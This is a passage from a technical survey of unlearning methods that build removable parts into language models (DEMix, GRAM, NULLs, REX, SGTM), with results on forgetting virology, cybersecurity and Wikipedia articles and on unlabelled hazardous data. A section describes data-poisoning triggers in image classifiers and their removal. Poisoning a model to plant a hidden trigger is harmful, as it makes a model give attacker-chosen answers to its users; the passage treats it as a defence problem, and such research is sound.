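Most search methods score each component by how much it affects the model's answers. The knowledge-neurons method, for example, scores individual neurons by their contribution to a factual prediction, then suppresses or amplifies the highest-scoring ones. A high-scoring neuron helps produce the answer, but the fact may not be stored there, or may also be stored elsewhere. Removing more components to catch those other copies can damage unrelated abilities, as the large drop in MMLU after forget-retain pruning shows.

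The components that matter can also change when a model is fine-tuned. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines methods that locate the important components once and then fine-tune the model. Gradient-based techniques did best among those it compares, which the paper attributes to their ability to pick out components that will matter after the update as well as before it. An unlearner needs roughly the same ability to predict which components will matter after an attacker fine-tunes the model.

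In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that had learned from corrupted data. They found that the success of searching for the responsible neurons depends on how much the bad examples have in common, which they call regularity. In a poisoning attack, every bad image carries the same small pattern, which makes the model give a chosen answer. A few neurons may be mostly responsible for the model's response to that pattern, and Potion, a method that looks for such a concentrated set, removes it well. If the corruption is a random set of wrong labels, the model has to memorize each case separately. There is no reason for those memories to be in the same place, and Potion fails badly.

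Knowledge in language models probably covers the whole range. The unrelated event dates that Deeb and Roger tested look more like the random labels, while a technique that many virology papers describe is closer to the shared pattern. Developers rarely know in advance which kind of knowledge a dangerous topic involves.

Example-tied dropout, another approach to memorization, randomly assigns each training example its own small set of neurons, alongside shared neurons that every example uses. Deleting the example-specific neurons works well for removing memorization of random wrong labels, because only those neurons could store the quirks of single examples. It doesn't remove patterns that many examples share, because the shared neurons learn them. Gradient routing avoids this problem by assigning the whole forget topic to one part of the network, so that what forget examples have in common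 can be stored there too.

REM applies that idea to an already trained model. It adds new, randomly initialized neurons to the classifier and uses an existing unlearning method to remove the known corruption from the original part. That step damages the model. The natural repair is to train on the remaining data, but if that data contains unnoticed corrupted examples, the model relearns the corruption. REM uses masks and a modified loss to direct this relearning into the new neurons, which it then drops or switches off.

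REM doesn't need the exact location of the corruption, but it does need an unlearning method that removes most of it from the original weights. The new neurons mainly capture what would otherwise return during repair. Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on two image datasets with two kinds of network, with between 10% and 100% of the bad examples known, and at three levels of regularity. REM did well throughout, while every other method failed in at least one setting. However, these tests used small classifiers that had to label corrupted images correctly, which is a different problem from removing a body of knowledge from a language model.

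The closest attempt at that is REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models from Jin, Ma and colleagues' *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). Each layer of these models has many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to every layer by copying the ones that hazardous text uses much more often than ordinary text does, and it weakens the originals. It then trains the model on both kinds of text, letting hazardous text update only the new experts and running ordinary text without them, which is close to SGTM's rules for forget and retain documents. Additional loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.

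The results show that knowledge a model already has is hard to move. The open model Intern-S2 scored 83.4% on WMDP biology before retraining. After retraining, it scored 79.4% with the new experts and 64.3% once Jin and colleagues deleted them. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left the score at 78.9%, so the new experts held some of the knowledge. Deleting the new experts also lowered the MMLU score by less than a point. But chance on WMDP is 25%, so most of the ability was still in the remaining weights. Some of it was in experts that had forgotten too little, and some was in parts such as attention, which REX keeps frozen while it moves the knowledge. Jin and colleagues therefore finished with a light round of RMU, which lowered the score to 29.6%. RMU alone lowered the original model's score to 37.4%.

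They also report that REX's score rises much less than RMU's after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. But they deleted REX's hazardous experts only after this fine-tuning, so those experts could have absorbed what the training taught, and deleting them would have removed it. The released model has no such experts, so anything a downloader teaches it has to go into the remaining weights.

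## How can one training run yield a model with many removable parts?

Gradient routing and SGTM set aside one part of a model for one unwanted topic, so a developer gets two versions, one with that part and one without it. Some developers will want more versions. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might need a model with knowledge of virology but not of how to break into computer networks, a security company might need the reverse, and the public version should probably have neither. Data filtering can produce all of these, but each version needs its own training run. With several other designs, the developer trains once, giving each topic or data source its own removable part, and chooses afterwards which parts to switch on.

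### One expert per domain

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version. It replaces the MLP block in each layer with eight parallel experts, one for each kind of text in the training data, such as court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. A document's label is the dataset it came from, so nobody has to classify it. During training, a court opinion passes through only the legal expert in each layer, but all the domains share the attention layers and the embeddings. When new text arrives without a label, the model weights the experts by how well each one has predicted the text so far.

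To remove a domain, they switched off its expert. They then compared the model's perplexity with that of a DEMix model retrained from scratch with old books from Project Gutenberg in place of the removed domain. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Removed domain | Perplexity with all experts on | With the domain's expert off | After retraining without the domain |
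|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News articles (RealNews) | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

In six of the eight domains, the model with the expert switched off still predicted the removed text better than the retrained model did. The shared attention layers and embeddings had also learned from that text, and switching off an expert does not change them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that the model has fully forgotten a domain, though they suspect that most domain-specific learning happens in the experts.

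*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues) extends the idea to separate data owners. Each owner trains an expert on private data beside a frozen public model, so a merged model can use the data without anyone sharing it. Because an owner's training changes no other shared weights, dropping that owner's expert removes everything the model learned from their data.

### A shared core with small modules

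DEMix has no MLP block that every domain uses, so each expert must learn ordinary language more or less by itself. This works when a domain has hundreds of millions of words or more, but the text on a dangerous topic is usually a tiny share of the training data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, deal with this in a design called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Each layer keeps one large MLP, the core, which runs on every token. Beside it sits a much smaller MLP, or module, for each sensitive domain. The output of the layer is

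$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The core's switch $m_1$ is always 1. Removing virology from the finished model means setting the virology module's switch to 0 in every layer, or deleting the module's weights.

GRAM draws each training batch from a single domain. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the other modules are off. The virology module always learns from the batch. The rest of the network, including the core, the attention layers and the embeddings, learns from it only with a probability called the auxiliary spread. On a batch of general text, the core always runs and learns. With a probability called the core robustness, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.

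SGTM instead switches the forget weights off for text it has labelled as retain data. GRAM occasionally switches on an extra module for general text because the core has to work in several configurations. If the core had only run alone on general text, it might do badly once a developer switched the virology module on. The auxiliary factor controls how often each domain's text appears in training. If it is 3, virology text appears three times as often as it otherwise would, and general text appears correspondingly less often.

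Two implementation details keep the parts separate. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps a running average of past gradients, so a weight can keep changing even when its current gradient is zero. GRAM therefore gives the core and each module their own optimizer and skips the update for parts that shouldn't learn. Large training runs also add up the gradients of several small batches before each update. If some of those batches are virology and others are general text, the training code has to sum their gradients separately, or the modules would learn from text meant for other parts of the network.

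### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score models by compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, record its loss on each domain throughout training, and fit a smooth curve $L(s)$ that gives the loss after $s$ steps. A model $M$ with loss $\ell_M$ on that domain then has the compute ratio

$$\text{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

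where $L^{-1}$ turns a loss back into the number of steps at which the baseline reached it.

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps, and its loss on virology is 2.80 after 30,000 steps and 2.60 at the end. If a GRAM model has a loss of 2.80 with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 30,000 / 100,000 = 0.30. With the module on, it might have a loss of 2.60 and a ratio of 1. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model's loss is lower than the baseline's final loss.

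The ratio makes domains comparable, since a loss of 2.6 may be good for virology and poor for children's stories. It also exaggerates small differences in loss, because loss falls very slowly late in training. On the power-law curve through the two points in this example, a ratio of 0.61 corresponds to a loss of about 2.68, only 3% above the baseline's. For a forgotten topic, the ratio of a filtered model is a much better target than zero, which is unrealistic. A model that has never read a virology paper still predicts most of the words in one, because most of them are ordinary English.

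### What the settings trade off

Roland and colleagues varied the two probabilities in a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The table gives compute ratios for general stories, topics whose module was on, and topics whose module was off.

| Setting | General stories | Retained topic | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Auxiliary spread 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
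| Core robustness 0 | 0.98 with modules off, 0.87 with one on | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Core robustness 1 | 0.79 with modules off | 0.92 | 0.71 |

A higher auxiliary spread raises all three columns. When the core learns from the sensitive text, the whole model gets better at language, including on the topics it is supposed to forget. At a spread of zero, the core never learns directly from that text, and the model forgets best but is weaker everywhere.

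When core robustness is zero, the model does well on general stories only with all the modules off. Between about 0.4 and 0.8, it reaches roughly 0.93 whether or not a module is on. At 1, some module is always on during general training, so the core comes to depend on having one, and performance drops when the developer removes them all. In earlier gradient routing, the core similarly came to rely on neurons that were due for deletion. Roland and colleagues recommend moderate values, about 0.3 to 0.5 for the auxiliary spread and 0.2 to 0.5 for core robustness.

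### Switching story topics on and off

The stories come from SimpleStories, a collection of two million stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave a module to each of the first four topics in alphabetical order (A Deadline or Time Limit, Alien Encounters, Bygone Eras and Cultural Traditions). The other 44 made up the general data. The core had 1,856 neurons per layer and each module had 192, so the model with one module on had 2,048 per layer, the same as the baseline.

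They tested five configurations, one with every module off and four with a single module on. For comparison, they trained five separate filtered models on the matching data. With Alien Encounters on, the GRAM model and the corresponding filtered model both had a ratio of 0.99 on stories about aliens. On the forgotten topic A Deadline or Time Limit, the filtered model had 0.65 and GRAM 0.61. The averages over all configurations were:

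| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtered model plus LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Lower numbers in the last column indicate better forgetting only if the model still does well at everything else. DEMix forgets well here because it never learned to write stories, which supports the worry about experts that must learn language from small amounts of data. The LoRA model, which scored 0.69, is also weaker overall. GRAM's advantage of 0.01 over filtering is within the error bars, so the two performed about equally.

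In a separate experiment, Roland and colleagues increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of training and the removable topics' 20% share fixed. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and between 0.89 and 0.91 on retained topics. On forgotten topics it ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and rose somewhat with the number of topics, which they attribute to each module having less text to learn from.

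### Four dual-use domains

Children's stories differ mostly in subject matter, and no story topic is dangerous. Roland and colleagues therefore trained a more realistic model with 800 million parameters. Its general data was about 16 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages and code, with some scientific papers. The four removable domains had 40 million tokens each, a quarter of a percent of the total:

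- virology papers
- cybersecurity papers, including ones on networks and operating systems
- nuclear physics papers and reports
- code in Lisp, a programming language that is uncommon elsewhere in the data and stands in for a company's private code

The general data included ordinary scientific papers because a model's familiarity with the format of a paper might otherwise affect how good it looked at virology. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core and had 49 million parameters. The auxiliary spread was 0.5 and the core robustness was 0.2. The auxiliary factor was 4 for Lisp and 3 for the other domains.

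Averaged over the five configurations, GRAM came close to the five filtered models on general text, retained domains and forgotten domains. In a summary post, Roland and colleagues add that GRAM was somewhat better than filtering on the retained domains. They credit transfer between domains, since a GRAM model trains on all four while a filtered model trains on at most one. The GRAM model also trained on sensitive text at three or four times its natural share, which may have helped.

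Switching off a module raised the loss mainly on a small set of words specific to its domain. As the multiplier on a module's output increased from 0 to 1, performance on its domain rose smoothly to the baseline's level, while performance on general text did not change. This is good evidence that the domain-specific ability was in the module.

The only evidence is losses and compute ratios. Roland and colleagues did not test the models on WMDP questions or practical virology tasks. They also did not try instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they don't know whether it would preserve the separation. Anthropic had not applied the method to its production models when the post came out in July 2026.

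### Add-on weights and combinations of modules

LoRA is a simpler way to build a model with removable parts. A developer trains an ordinary model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small set of add-on weights for each sensitive domain. Deleting the virology add-on leaves a model that was never trained on the virology papers, so the removal is exact, while GRAM can only approximate it. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, LoRA matched GRAM on all the main measures.

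Roland and colleagues note that their setting favoured LoRA, whose add-on weights have limited capacity, because each domain had only 40 million tokens of training data. To test whether the shape of the parts mattered, they built a version of GRAM with LoRA-style modules and trained small MLP modules on top of a filtered model, using 100 million parameters in both cases. The GRAM variant behaved like the original GRAM and the MLP modules behaved like LoRA, so the differences between GRAM and LoRA come from when and how the parts learn.

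GRAM and LoRA differ most clearly when several parts are on at once. Turning on all four GRAM modules gave the same virology performance as turning on the virology module alone, but turning on all four LoRA add-ons made performance worse in every category. This matters for access control because four modules that combine freely give 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs.

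The GRAM modules combine surprisingly well, given that the model never trained with all of them on, and Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation. The core may get used to working with different modules because a random one sometimes joins it on general text. Each LoRA add-on instead trains alone against a frozen model, so nothing prepares the model for several added together. This explanation is only a guess. The reported comparison covers virology alone and all four domains together, so most of the sixteen combinations remain untested.

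GRAM's other advantage over LoRA and filtering shows up when half of the training data has no labels.

### A removable part for every article

Giving each domain its own module is practical for four domains or perhaps twenty, but not for a developer who may have to remove any one of a million documents, for example because a publisher has withdrawn permission. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model on Wikipedia so that each of about six million articles can be removed separately. They call such models NULLs.

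NULLs avoids needing six million modules by letting the parts overlap. In its Wikipedia model, each MLP layer has 500 backbone neurons, which run on every article, and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, of which each article uses 100. A pseudo-random number generator seeded with the article's title picks those 100, so the same title always gives the same neurons and the developer needn't store the choice. The layer multiplies the output of every other sink by zero. Those sinks have no effect on the prediction and get no gradient, so only the backbone and the article's own sinks learn from the article in that layer.

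Two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks. But each sink is used by one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles, so no neuron is specific to a single article. Only the combination of 100 sinks is unique to each article.

Ordinary training determines which facts go where, since the training rule doesn't specify this. Ghosal and colleagues explain the result by interference, in which learning from one article partly overwrites what the model learned from others.

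1. When the model reads the article, the backbone and the article's sinks both get an update that makes the fact more likely.
2. Until the model reads that article again, other articles keep changing the weights. All six million of them update the backbone, but only one in 80 updates any given sink, so the sinks keep more of the fact.
3. At the next reading, the sinks already supply much of the answer. The loss is lower, and the backbone gets a smaller update than before.
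4. Over several readings, the sinks come to hold the fact and the backbone's share fades away.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the backbone and the sinks each contribute a number towards a fact, and the model has learned the fact when their contributions add up to 1. Each time the model reads the fact, the two split the remaining error equally. Before the next reading, interference reduces the backbone's contribution to 10% of its value and the sinks' contribution to 90%.

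| Reading | Backbone and sinks just after reading | Backbone and sinks before the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.05 and 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.03 and 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.02 and 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.11 and 0.89 | 0.01 and 0.80 |

The percentages are invented, but Ghosal and colleagues did make seven passes over Wikipedia. By the end, removing the sinks would erase almost everything the model had learned about the fact.

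The backbone instead learns facts that appear in many articles. Each article has its own sinks, but all the articles update the same backbone, so it relearns a shared fact before interference can erase it. This leaves little for the sinks to learn. Example-tied dropout also leaves common patterns in its shared neurons. This is a drawback when removing a pattern that runs through the bad data, but useful when removing one article from an encyclopedia. An earlier design by Ghosal and others, called memorization sinks, also collected memorized text in a pool of neurons, but it didn't link the neurons to particular sources.

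### Removing one Wikipedia article

The model had one billion parameters and was trained on about 32 billion tokens. To test it, Ghosal and colleagues took factual sentences from articles and had GPT-5 turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions, each with a correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. They scored the model by its truth ratio, which is the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of the wrong ones, adjusted for length. They counted the model as knowing a fact if the ratio was above 1.

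They compared three conditions. In one, the article's own sinks were on. In another, the sinks of the most similar other article took their place. The last was a model retrained from scratch without the article. They sorted the facts in an article into three groups:

- Unique facts appear only in that article, and the retrained model gets them wrong.
- Inferred facts also appear only in that article, but the retrained model gets them right anyway, probably by working them out from related material.
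- Shared facts appear in several articles.

With the article's sinks off, the truth ratio of unique facts dropped sharply, while the ratios of inferred and shared facts stayed about the same. The retrained model showed the same pattern. Its results were used to sort the facts found in only one article into unique and inferred, so its own scores for those facts fall on the expected side of 1 automatically. The NULLs model's matching results are evidence because that model played no part in the sorting.

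Gradient ascent and NPO did much worse. Ghosal and colleagues ran them on the target article for up to five passes, and both methods damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed the article's own facts.

They also varied the number of sinks per article and the size of the sink pool in models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia. The model learned more with more sinks per article. With an article's sinks on, the average truth ratio on its facts rose from about 1 with 50 sinks to about 5.8 with 250, while the score with the sinks off did not consistently change. With a smaller pool, articles shared more of their sinks, the model learned less, and slightly more of each article leaked into the backbone, which fits the interference explanation.

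In another experiment, they used much larger sources. They trained a model on 3.8 billion tokens from web pages and the seven Harry Potter books, automatically sorted the web pages into 5,000 groups by meaning, and treated the books as one more group. With the books' sinks turned off, the model's loss on the books and its answers to 200 questions about them matched those of a model trained without them.

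Isolating sources could make the model worse at everything else. Ghosal and colleagues compared NULLs with an ordinary transformer of the same size on four general tests.

| Test | NULLs | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 64.3% | 64.5% |
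| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Average | 56.0% | 55.5% |

Every difference is within its margin of error. But guessing would score 50% on Winogrande and PIQA, which have two options per question, and both models are close to that on Winogrande. The tests show that NULLs did not break the model, but they are weak evidence of how NULLs would affect a model good enough for people to use.

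Ghosal and colleagues evaluated removal with the article's sinks switched off but still in the model. That is enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers. If the company published the weights, anyone who knew the article's title and how the generator works could switch the sinks back on. The developer can make the removal permanent by setting the article's sinks to zero, but other articles use those sinks too. One deletion would zero about one of the 100 sinks that each other article uses. With masks chosen at random, about 55 deletions would zero half of the pool. A developer who expected thousands of requests would need a far larger pool or another permanent way to remove the knowledge.

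### Moving knowledge into new experts after pretraining

DEMix, GRAM and NULLs arrange knowledge while the model first learns it. REX, from October 2026, rearranges it in a mixture-of-experts model after pretraining. Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and moved either biology or cybersecurity knowledge in each. In each layer, the router picks eight experts per token, out of 256 in the Qwen and Intern models and 128 in the Gemma model.

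REX chooses which experts to copy by how much more often they are used on hazardous text than on ordinary text, because the experts used most on hazardous text tend to be general-purpose. It then weakens the originals without removing them entirely. At full strength, they would compete with the copies for hazardous tokens, but setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability. Jin and colleagues multiplied the originals by between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model and topic.

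Training then changes only the experts and the router. Two extra loss terms steer the router. The first penalizes the model when the new experts receive too little of the routing weight on hazardous text or too much on ordinary text. In the Qwen model, for instance, the penalty applies if their share falls below 75% on biology text or rises above 2% on ordinary text. The second keeps the new experts out of the router's top eight on ordinary text. After training on up to 164 million tokens of hazardous text, the new experts' share on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, for which there was much less training data, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%.

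In the last step, Jin and colleagues apply RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers. They can then put the new experts back to get a full model for authorized users. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%.

| Model and topic | Original | New experts deleted | Also after RMU | New experts put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 80.8% |
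| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 46.5% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 38.9% |

Deleting the new experts leaves the Qwen model at 62.9% on biology, so the remaining weights still hold most of its above-chance biology knowledge. RMU then hides that knowledge by scrambling the activations in three layers. Putting the new experts back raises accuracy by 48.4 points. Jin and colleagues emphasize this gain and conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts, which is a stronger claim than their table supports. With the new experts back in place, most of the routing weight on biology text goes to them, which may simply let the signal bypass the scrambled experts and reach knowledge in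 later layers that nobody removed. If so, a good part of the gain comes from the new experts undoing RMU.

A test on Intern-S2 suggests that the extra losses and masks help only a little. Biology accuracy after deletion was 64.3% with the full method and 68.4% with only the rule that hazardous text updates just the new experts, which is SGTM's rule applied to a finished model. The rule stops new knowledge from entering the old experts, but it doesn't remove what they learned in pretraining. GRAM and SGTM avoid that problem by applying their rules from the first step of training.

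### Who labels the data, and how finely

A removable part is useful only if its contents match what the developer will later want to remove. In all five designs, the match depends on how someone divided the training data.

| Method | Who supplies the labels | Removable parts in the experiments | When someone chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | The developer, from each document's dataset | 8 kinds of text | Before training |
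| FlexOlmo | Each data owner, by training on its own data | 7 datasets | When the owner trains an expert |
| GRAM | The developer, by topic | 4 domains, or up to 20 story topics | Before training |
| NULLs | Nobody, if titles or automatic grouping will do | About 6 million articles, or 5,001 groups | Before training |
| REX | The developer, with a collection of hazardous text | 1 topic per model | After pretraining |

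NULLs has by far the finest-grained parts and needs the least human labelling, which suits requests about copyright or privacy. It is poorly suited to dangerous topics if each document is its own source. A laboratory technique described in fifty papers is a shared fact, so it would stay in the backbone even after a developer switched off any one paper's sinks. The developer would have to group the papers into a single source before training. The Harry Potter experiment shows that this can work for a group with an obvious boundary, but the boundary between dangerous virology and ordinary biology is far less obvious. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet handle requests that cut across the sources defined before training.

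GRAM can remove a whole domain but not a single paper, and someone must decide in advance which domains are sensitive. REX lets a developer decide later, but it moves only part of the knowledge.

The labels also miss some relevant text. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets, so a paper from the virology collection counted as virology, while a web page about viruses counted as general text. Their 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages almost certainly included some pages about viruses, and the core could learn from them. The filtered models trained on the same pages, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. But forgetting a domain in these experiments means forgetting one specialist collection of papers, and the model keeps whatever it learned about viruses elsewhere.

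## What happens when some of the harmful training data is not labelled?

The labels in most of these experiments were close to perfect, because the researchers had assembled the datasets themselves. A developer who wants to remove virology from ordinary web text has to find it first, and will miss some of it. Missed documents make data filtering much less effective, because the model trains on them like any other text. Localization may work better, because unlabelled text could still mostly update the weights that the developer plans to delete, an effect called absorption.

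### Why missed documents defeat a filter

Filtering either removes a document or leaves it in to train the whole model, so the result depends on how well a classifier sorts the documents. Pretraining datasets are so large that developers need classifiers that take little compute, and these make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues found 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision).

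Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones. At those rates, the classifier would remove 9,800 of them and about 12,500 harmless documents, and would miss the other 200 hazardous ones. Lowering its threshold would catch some of the 200, but it would also remove more harmless text.

The same classifier would miss 20,000 documents in a collection a hundred times larger. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious documents in the training data. This research found that the number of documents needed to change a model's behavior stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. If the same is true of documents containing dangerous knowledge, larger models will need more accurate classifiers. It may not be, because attackers design their documents to produce one particular behavior, and ordinary virology papers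 aren't designed that way.

### How absorption might work

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption to explain why routing a limited set of examples seemed to localize a much broader ability. Their account has three steps:

1. Routing the labelled examples to one region of the network creates features there that are useful for a wider range of text.
2. Those features also help to predict related text that has no label, which lowers the loss on it.
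3. Because the loss is already lower, the rest of the network gets a weaker push to learn the same features.

They add that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it, since the unlabelled text trains them further.

The two-weight model used earlier to explain gradient routing also illustrates the second and third steps numerically. The starting weights and learning rate are the same, and every forget example again has inputs (1, 1) and the correct answer 3. A labelled example updates only $w_2$, while an unlabelled one updates both weights. The last column gives the most that $w_1$ can learn from any number of unlabelled examples.

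| Labelled examples seen first | Remaining error | Most that $w_1$ can gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

After eight labelled examples, $w_2$ supplies almost the whole answer, so $w_1$ has little left to learn. Real training mixes labelled and unlabelled examples from the start. If they alternate, beginning with a labelled one, $w_1$ gains 0.60, which is less than 1.00 but still a lot of leaked knowledge. This shows that absorption is possible, but only experiments can show how strong it is in a real network.

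It also explains why absorption should fail in DEMix, where only one expert per layer runs on each document. An unlabelled virology paper goes through the general expert while the virology expert is off. In the two-weight model, this means $w_1$ has to predict the answer alone. Its error is 2.5 no matter how much $w_2$ has already learned, and with enough unlabelled examples $w_1$ learns the entire answer. The second step never happens, because the virology expert's features can't help with text that the expert doesn't process. Cloud and colleagues saw signs of absorption in their gradient routing experiments but not in their DEMix test.

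### Hiding labels at random

Cloud and colleagues tested partial labelling on the children's stories, using about 80,000 stories involving trees as the forget set. They labelled only some of these and treated the rest as retain stories in both training and unlearning. The test stories always had correct labels. They compared Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA) with data filtering, RMU and a version of DEMix that had one expert for forget stories and one for everything else. They measured how much each method raised the loss on forget stories, and how much of that rise remained after fine-tuning on 64 forget stories.

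Whenever some labels were missing, ERA did best on both measures, ahead of even the filtered model. Both measures subtract the forget loss each model had before unlearning, so ERA's lead isn't simply due to its models being weaker to begin with. But the subtraction doesn't correct for the damage done by deleting neurons.

Unless every forget story (a story about trees) had a label, deleting DEMix's forget expert lowered the loss on forget stories, so the model got better at the topic it was supposed to forget. The forget expert had trained only on the labelled tree stories. The other expert had trained on all the unlabelled tree stories and the much larger set of remaining stories, and it had become the better of the two at stories about trees.

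More labels improved forgetting but worsened general performance, because ERA's loss on stories without trees rose with the amount of data routed. When all the harmful data is labelled, there is little reason to use ERA.

Shilov and colleagues ran a similar test with their bilingual model, gradually moving Spanish stories from the labelled forget class into the unlabelled class. The Spanish data contained 718 million tokens, so a filter that misses 1% of it leaves about 7 million Spanish tokens in the training data. With filtering, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few stories got through. It fell more slowly with the original gradient routing, and slowest with SGTM. Models trained with SGTM forgot Spanish nearly as well with 20% of the stories unlabelled as with none. They forgot more Spanish than filtered models at every error rate above zero, though filtered models had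 a lower loss on English.

Roland and colleagues went further with GRAM and removed the labels from half of all the training data. This left about 40 million tokens of sensitive text unlabelled across the four dual-use domains. The model had 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabelled text as general text. GRAM switched on all four modules for each unlabelled batch, because the correct module was unknown, and trained the whole network on it. The table gives compute ratios with every module or add-on removed, averaged over three runs.

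| Method, with half of the labels | General text | Forgotten domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | not stated separately | 0.85 |

GRAM forgot far more than filtering or LoRA and lost a little general performance. Filtering and LoRA had the same score for forgetting because deleting the LoRA add-on can't remove what the filtered model beneath it learned from unlabelled virology papers. GRAM scored slightly higher on general text than a model filtered with perfect labels, which scored 0.92. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's higher score to useful transfer from the sensitive text.

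However, this result required shrinking the modules from 10% to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary MLP layer, and the core to 95%. Smaller modules may have been necessary because the modules now learned from half of all the general text, and smaller ones would have less room for it. A developer would need to know roughly how many labels were missing to choose the right sizes.

The test also deleted all four modules together, so it showed that much of the unlabelled sensitive text went into removable parts, but not that virology went into the virology module. Because every module learned from every unlabelled batch, some virology knowledge could have ended up in the cybersecurity module. That would do no harm in a public model, but it would give a security company access to knowledge it should not have. In their summary post, Roland and colleagues say that the modules unrelated to a batch learned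 far less from it than the relevant one. They base this on the large drop in performance after deletion, but deleting all the modules at once can't show how much each one learned. They also call absorption a hypothesis that they have not examined directly.

### Which weights does unlabelled text update?

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption inside the network. They took an SGTM model trained with perfect Spanish labels and gave it test stories in both languages with all the masks switched off, as if none were labelled. For each story, they divided the size of the gradient on the forget weights by the size of those weights, and did the same for the retain weights. This relative gradient norm measures how strongly a story pushes each part of the network to change, relative to the size of that part's weights.

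Spanish stories mainly updated the forget weights, while English stories mainly updated the retain weights. The forget weights also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English. This matches the prediction of absorption that once a region has specialized in Spanish, Spanish stories will update that region even without a mask.

The retain weights fit the prediction less well. They received only slightly stronger updates from English than from Spanish, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. We would therefore expect the retain weights to learn a lot of Spanish, yet the model forgot Spanish well with 20% of the stories unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the size of a gradient is not enough to explain this and that its direction probably matters. A Spanish story might, for example, push the retain weights towards something useful in both languages, such as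 the usual plot of a children's story, but nobody has checked this.

The measurement is also weaker evidence than it first appears, for two reasons. First, it comes from a finished model trained with perfect labels, so it shows what an unlabelled story would do after localization has worked, not in the harder period early in training, when the forget weights have not yet specialized. Second, the retain weights make up about 97% of the neurons and attention heads, so even a small proportional change to them could store a lot of information.

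### Leakage

Leakage puts a number on how much unlabelled forget text influences the weights that remain after deletion. Shilov and colleagues calculated it as follows.

1. Train several ordinary models on all the English data plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and record the Spanish loss of each.
2. Train an SGTM model with some of the Spanish unlabelled, delete its forget weights, and measure its Spanish loss.
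3. Find the two ordinary models whose Spanish losses lie on either side of that value, and interpolate to estimate how many Spanish tokens would give an ordinary model the same loss.
4. Divide that number by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

With $n_{\text{equiv}}$ for the estimate in the third step and $n_{\text{unlabelled}}$ for the tokens without labels,

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{n_{\text{equiv}}}{n_{\text{unlabelled}}}$$

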